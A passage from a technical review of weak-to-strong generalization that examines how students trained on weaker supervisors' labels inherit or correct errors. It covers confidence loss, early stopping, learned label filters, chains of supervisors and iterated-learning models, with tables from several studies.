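where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss the student could reach with true labels. With 5% wrong labels and $\alpha^* = 0$, the student could be wrong on up to 10%. Three links could turn 5% into 40% even if the questions got no harder. This is only a worst case, and it cannot explain why real students do better than their supervisors.

The comparison is weakest where a step in difficulty takes the place of the shift size. An input that moves by less than the margin cannot cross the boundary, but a slightly harder chess puzzle need not resemble an easier one. Burns and colleagues tested a change in difficulty alone by training models on easy chess puzzles with true labels, using difficulty ratings based on how people had fared on the puzzles. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300, improved on the average test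 puzzle. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as the same models without any puzzle training, or slightly worse, even though their training labels were correct.

The student also differs from its supervisor in ability and pretraining, so making no progress here means reproducing the supervisor's predictions. The log loss on a soft label is still lowest when the student matches the supervisor's probability, so a student that can imitate its supervisor perfectly will do so if it has unlimited data. Hard labels do not remove this problem, because a student that fits them perfectly makes the same decisions with more confidence. A weak-to-strong student that does better than its labels must draw on something the supervisor lacks.

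Burns and colleagues hope that the student already has the knowledge it needs from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code may already represent whether the code does what the user asked, in which case the supervisor only has to indicate which question to answer. Early stopping keeps the model close to the outdated supervisor in gradual self-training, but in a chain the student starts from its own pretrained weights, so stopping early keeps it closer to what it learned in pretraining.

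### Adding the student's own verdicts

Burns and colleagues tried to strengthen the student's own knowledge with an auxiliary confidence loss. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability for the positive class and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own hardened prediction, equal to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. They set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch was above it. The weight $\alpha$ rose in a straight line from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

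Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, this is the same as training on one mixed label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 10% chance of being correct, while the student's prediction is above the threshold and so hardens to 1. The mixed label is 0.10 at the start, when $\alpha = 0$, and 0.775 at $\alpha = 0.75$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the mixed label favours the student's class whatever the supervisor's label is. The supervisor can still lower the student's confidence in that answer, and its labels on other examples can still change the student's prediction. But after a short period of weak supervision, the method becomes mostly hard-label self-training.

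The balanced threshold also keeps self-training from collapsing to a single class, because half of every batch always gets a positive label. This works only because Burns and colleagues balanced the classes beforehand. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the class shares from the supervisor's predictions, which may be wrong.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in ability, or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with true labels. The method needs a task with only two or a few classes, so Burns and colleagues did not use it for chess moves.

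Later tests reproduced both the gain and the harm. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on labels from GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). Their method uses the supervisor's label only where the student does not seem to know the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

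| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student trained on true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. The fine-tuned student was right only 66% of the time, so the loss reinforced many wrong answers. When the supervisor was instead Qwen-1.8B, which had 79% accuracy on BoolQ, the confidence loss improved the student from 80.9% to 82.5%. This fits the condition that a model must start out accurate enough to correct itself through self-training, though three datasets are too few to show how accurate is enough.

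### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Early in training, a student tends to learn the task, and later it learns the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this on chatbot preferences when the gap in ability between supervisor and student was large. Accuracy rose, then fell before the student had seen all the data once. The student was learning how the supervisor behaves. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen, doesn't explain the drop because most examples were still new.

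To measure the damage, they stopped training when accuracy on true labels was highest, which a real supervisor could not do. This raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. When the gap in ability was large, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones added 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 5 with the confidence loss. With the confidence loss, the student repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often, which probably explains much of the method's benefit.

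Standard regularization helped much less than in Kumar and colleagues' ablation. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout, and a method that allows only low-rank changes to the weights, but none gave a significant improvement. They point out that their larger students were already poor at imitating the weak supervisor's errors, even though nothing in the training prevented it. Regularization could matter more for students that imitate those errors well.

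Whether a student can correct its supervisor's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every wrong label, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. With both kinds of error present, training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and the student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the random errors were added.

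In a more extreme test, each question included a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion, so the student could read off the label. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Human supervisors may face a similar problem, because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. If so, a capable student could learn to report a person's judgement, including its mistakes, more easily than today's large models learn to copy small ones.

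### Adding links

Intermediate models should help if small steps preserve more than large ones. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess, where the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the gap in ability grew. A weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught another, which taught the largest, with 50,000 new puzzles from the same source at each step. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it levelled off with direct teaching. The chain brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences. They had expected this, because the PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap grew.

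Two later studies report numbers for longer chains. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Only the smallest learned from true answers, through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Each larger model then wrote its own solutions and learned from the probabilities its teacher gave to each piece of text in them. In a variant, the student learned from how reinforcement learning had changed the teacher's probabilities, while a penalty kept the student close to its starting point.

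*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) ran a chain of models on chess puzzles, from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B, with and without a filter on the labels. The filter is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. The table compares the largest student when taught directly by the smallest model with the same student at the end of a chain.

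| Experiment | Direct teaching | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, teacher's probabilities | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, teacher's change in probabilities | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, all labels | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, filtered labels | 44.1% | 48.2% |

Chains helped in chess but not in mathematics, which matches Burns and colleagues' explanation. The unfiltered gain of one point is too small to be strong evidence, and each of Bao and colleagues' figures comes from a single run, so their losses of less than a point could be due to chance. But all eight of their chains ended with worse results than teaching a student of the same size directly.

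An intermediate model can also be more accurate than the expert that taught it, yet teach the next model slightly less well. In Bao and colleagues' chain, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% after learning from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert that scored 39.8%. A 3-billion-parameter student then reached 60.4% when taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 61.4% when taught by the expert. A possible reason is that each handover loses some of what the expert learned from true answers. If so, accuracy alone is a poor way to choose the next supervisor.

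In the same study, first training a student for one pass to copy solutions written by the smallest expert lowered its accuracy nearly to the expert's own. The largest student lost 32 points. Even after later training on its own solutions, its best score was 19.4 points lower than without this first stage.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, measured separately what a chain should pass on and what it should not. They instructed four small models to answer questions like a pirate, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on those answers, and then trained GPT-4o mini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for content, which depends on the student's own ability, and for style, which only the supervisor teaches. They compared the chain with two other methods. One imitates the confidence loss by training the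 student on both the weak answer and its own answer to each question. The other shows the student some weak answers, asks it to write new ones in the same manner, and trains it on the new ones. The table averages the grades over the four small models, on 100 questions from each of two test sets.

| Method | Content, TruthfulQA | Style, TruthfulQA | Content, AlpacaEval | Style, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
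| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers plus the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Weak answers rewritten by the student | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The chain passed on the pirate style along with the small models' poor answers. Adding the student's own answers protected the content but weakened the style, because those answers were not in that style. A regularizer that favours the student's existing behaviour limits how much the student learns of both the supervisor's errors and what the supervisor is meant to teach. Rewriting worked better because the student took the style from the examples and the facts from its own knowledge.

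Somerstep and colleagues also object to judging success by whether a student outperforms its supervisor, because that student may still do worse than it would have without fine-tuning. This happened in some of Burns and colleagues' chess results, where students of much weaker supervisors scored below the same models without fine-tuning. For a chain, the fair test at each link is whether the supervisor improved the student.

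In all of these chains, the students became more capable from one link to the next but the questions got no harder, so the experiments do not test the step in which a supervisor has to label questions beyond its own level.

### Firm verdicts and hidden doubt

Kumar and colleagues' results might suggest that each supervisor in a chain should pass on hard labels, so that students do not copy their teacher's uncertainty. But the experiments on chains offer little direct evidence on this. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels for chess moves, so the type of label varied with the task.

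A firm verdict also removes information that a later checker could use. Suppose model 1 gives a piece of code a 60% chance of being safe. A checker further along finds evidence that is four times as likely if the code is unsafe. If it knows the original probability, it can combine the two by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac14 = 0.375,$$

which gives a 27% chance that the code is safe. But if model 2 trained on the verdict "safe" and now reports 98%, the same evidence leaves 92%. If the checker sees only the word "safe" and knows that such verdicts are right 85% of the time, it arrives at 59%. In both cases the code passes a check that it should have failed.

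Several supervisors can pass on more than a single probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, train a student on labels from several weak models, weighted by each model's confidence. The student learns to predict a distribution over possible opinions, so it can distinguish a question on which there is little evidence from one on which many supervisors have disagreed, even when the average probability is the same for both.

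A supervisor could pass on more than the label used for training. Each student could train on hard labels while the original probabilities and the reasons for each label stay on record for later checkers. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), students trained on bare answers to mathematics problems did worse than their teachers, scoring 13.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 11.4% on MATH, a harder set. Students also given the teacher's reasoning steps scored 75.2% and 27.2%. Reasoning steps give a student something to compare with its own knowledge.

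#### Passing verdicts with abstentions

A supervisor could also give hard labels only where it is reliable, which corresponds to the confidence filter in gradual self-training. Burns and colleagues tested a similar filter, keeping the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped only when the weak labels were around 60% accurate and stopped helping at 70% to 80%, although the labels were generally well calibrated.

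The learned filter did better than one based on the teacher's confidence. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, it raised the largest student's chess score from 38.1% to 44.1% in a single step, while the confidence filter reached only 37.5%. About 95% of the labels the learned filter kept were right. Chains then added to the gain, as the table of chains shows. The filtered student at the end of the chain also did better than a student trained on an equal number of true labels, which scored 40.0%.

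This success had two conditions that a chain of increasing difficulty would lack. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on puzzles with true labels from the same source as the unlabelled ones. When they trained it on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to a harder set, only 69% of the labels it kept were right. The filter also preferred easier puzzles, though that alone did not explain the largest students' gains, because a random sample of labels with the same range of difficulty did no better than an unfiltered one. But if a supervisor abstains on hard questions, the next model has to learn to answer them from easy ones, and that approach failed on the hardest chess puzzles even with true labels.

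Abstention is expensive as well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to choose a threshold with a small labelled set. For each threshold, they take the observed share of wrong labels $\hat r$ among the $n$ labelled examples that pass, and add an allowance for chance:

$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For any threshold fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels is below $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They then take the lowest threshold at which $U$ is within the limit. With a limit of 10% wrong labels, their example kept 16.1% of the labels. To meet the same limit with $\delta = 0.05$ and 5% observed errors, about 600 labelled examples have to pass the threshold. If only 16.1% pass, someone has to label about 3,700. Each link with harder questions would need a new set, labelled by someone who can answer them.

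Lang and colleagues train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using another dataset with true labels. If the predicted score is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. Unlike the confidence loss, this does not reinforce every answer the student gives. The method did modestly better than the others, but the student recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor. The method also gives checkers a useful record of which answers came from the supervisor and which from the student.

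### Where a long chain ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, modelled a chain of learners in which each generation learns a language from examples produced by the previous one. All the learners share a prior, which gives the probability of each possible language before they hear any examples, and each learner updates these probabilities as examples arrive. If each learner then picks a language at random according to its updated probabilities, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first generation spoke.

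Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed that learners who always choose the most probable language can exaggerate a weak bias. Suppose there are two possible rules, A and B, and every learner starts out 60% in favour of A. Each learner hears two examples, and each example points to the teacher's rule with probability 70%. Learners who choose at random according to their updated probabilities end up holding A 60% of the time. Learners who choose the more probable rule adopt B only if both examples point to it, because the prior decides a tie. That happens 49% of the time if the teacher holds B and 9% of the time if the teacher holds A, so A's long-run share is

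$$\frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.09} = 85\%.$$

A prior of only 51% in favour of A would give the same 85%. A chain that began with B is at B about 16% of the time after five generations, almost exactly B's long-run share.

Choosing the more probable rule resembles hardening, since the learner settles on one answer and teaches it as if it were certain. But a model trained on thousands of labels learns much more from its teacher than a learner who hears two examples, so its chain drifts more slowly. Later models in a chain may also have better priors because they have more pretraining. Still, models trained on much the same text are likely to share some mistakes, and adding links will not remove a mistake that every student leans towards.

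Regularization is a bias of this kind, and it corrects errors only towards what it favours. Somerstep and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression, when training pulls the student towards its original state with strength $\eta$. If $b_w^2$ is the squared error of the supervisor's model and $b_s^2$ that of the untrained student, the trained student's expected squared error is at least

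$$\frac{b_w^2 + \eta^2\, b_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

(Their full bound has a further nonnegative term.) If both errors are 1, the expression is smallest at $\eta = 1$, where it is 0.5. Mixing two biased sources can therefore do better than either alone, but no choice of $\eta$ and no amount of weakly labelled data brings the error to zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also concludes that combining a biased source model with biased weak labels does not generally lead to the right answer.

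Evidence from outside the chain changes the outcome. In the example of the two rules, suppose B is true and one of each learner's two examples comes from a source that points to B 70% of the time, whatever the teacher believes. The long-run share of B then rises from 15% to 29%. If both examples come from that source, it rises to 49%, and it is not higher because the prior favours A. A chain of supervisors would likewise need some true labels at later links, on questions as hard as the ones the models are answering there, and enough of them to outweigh what the students already believe.
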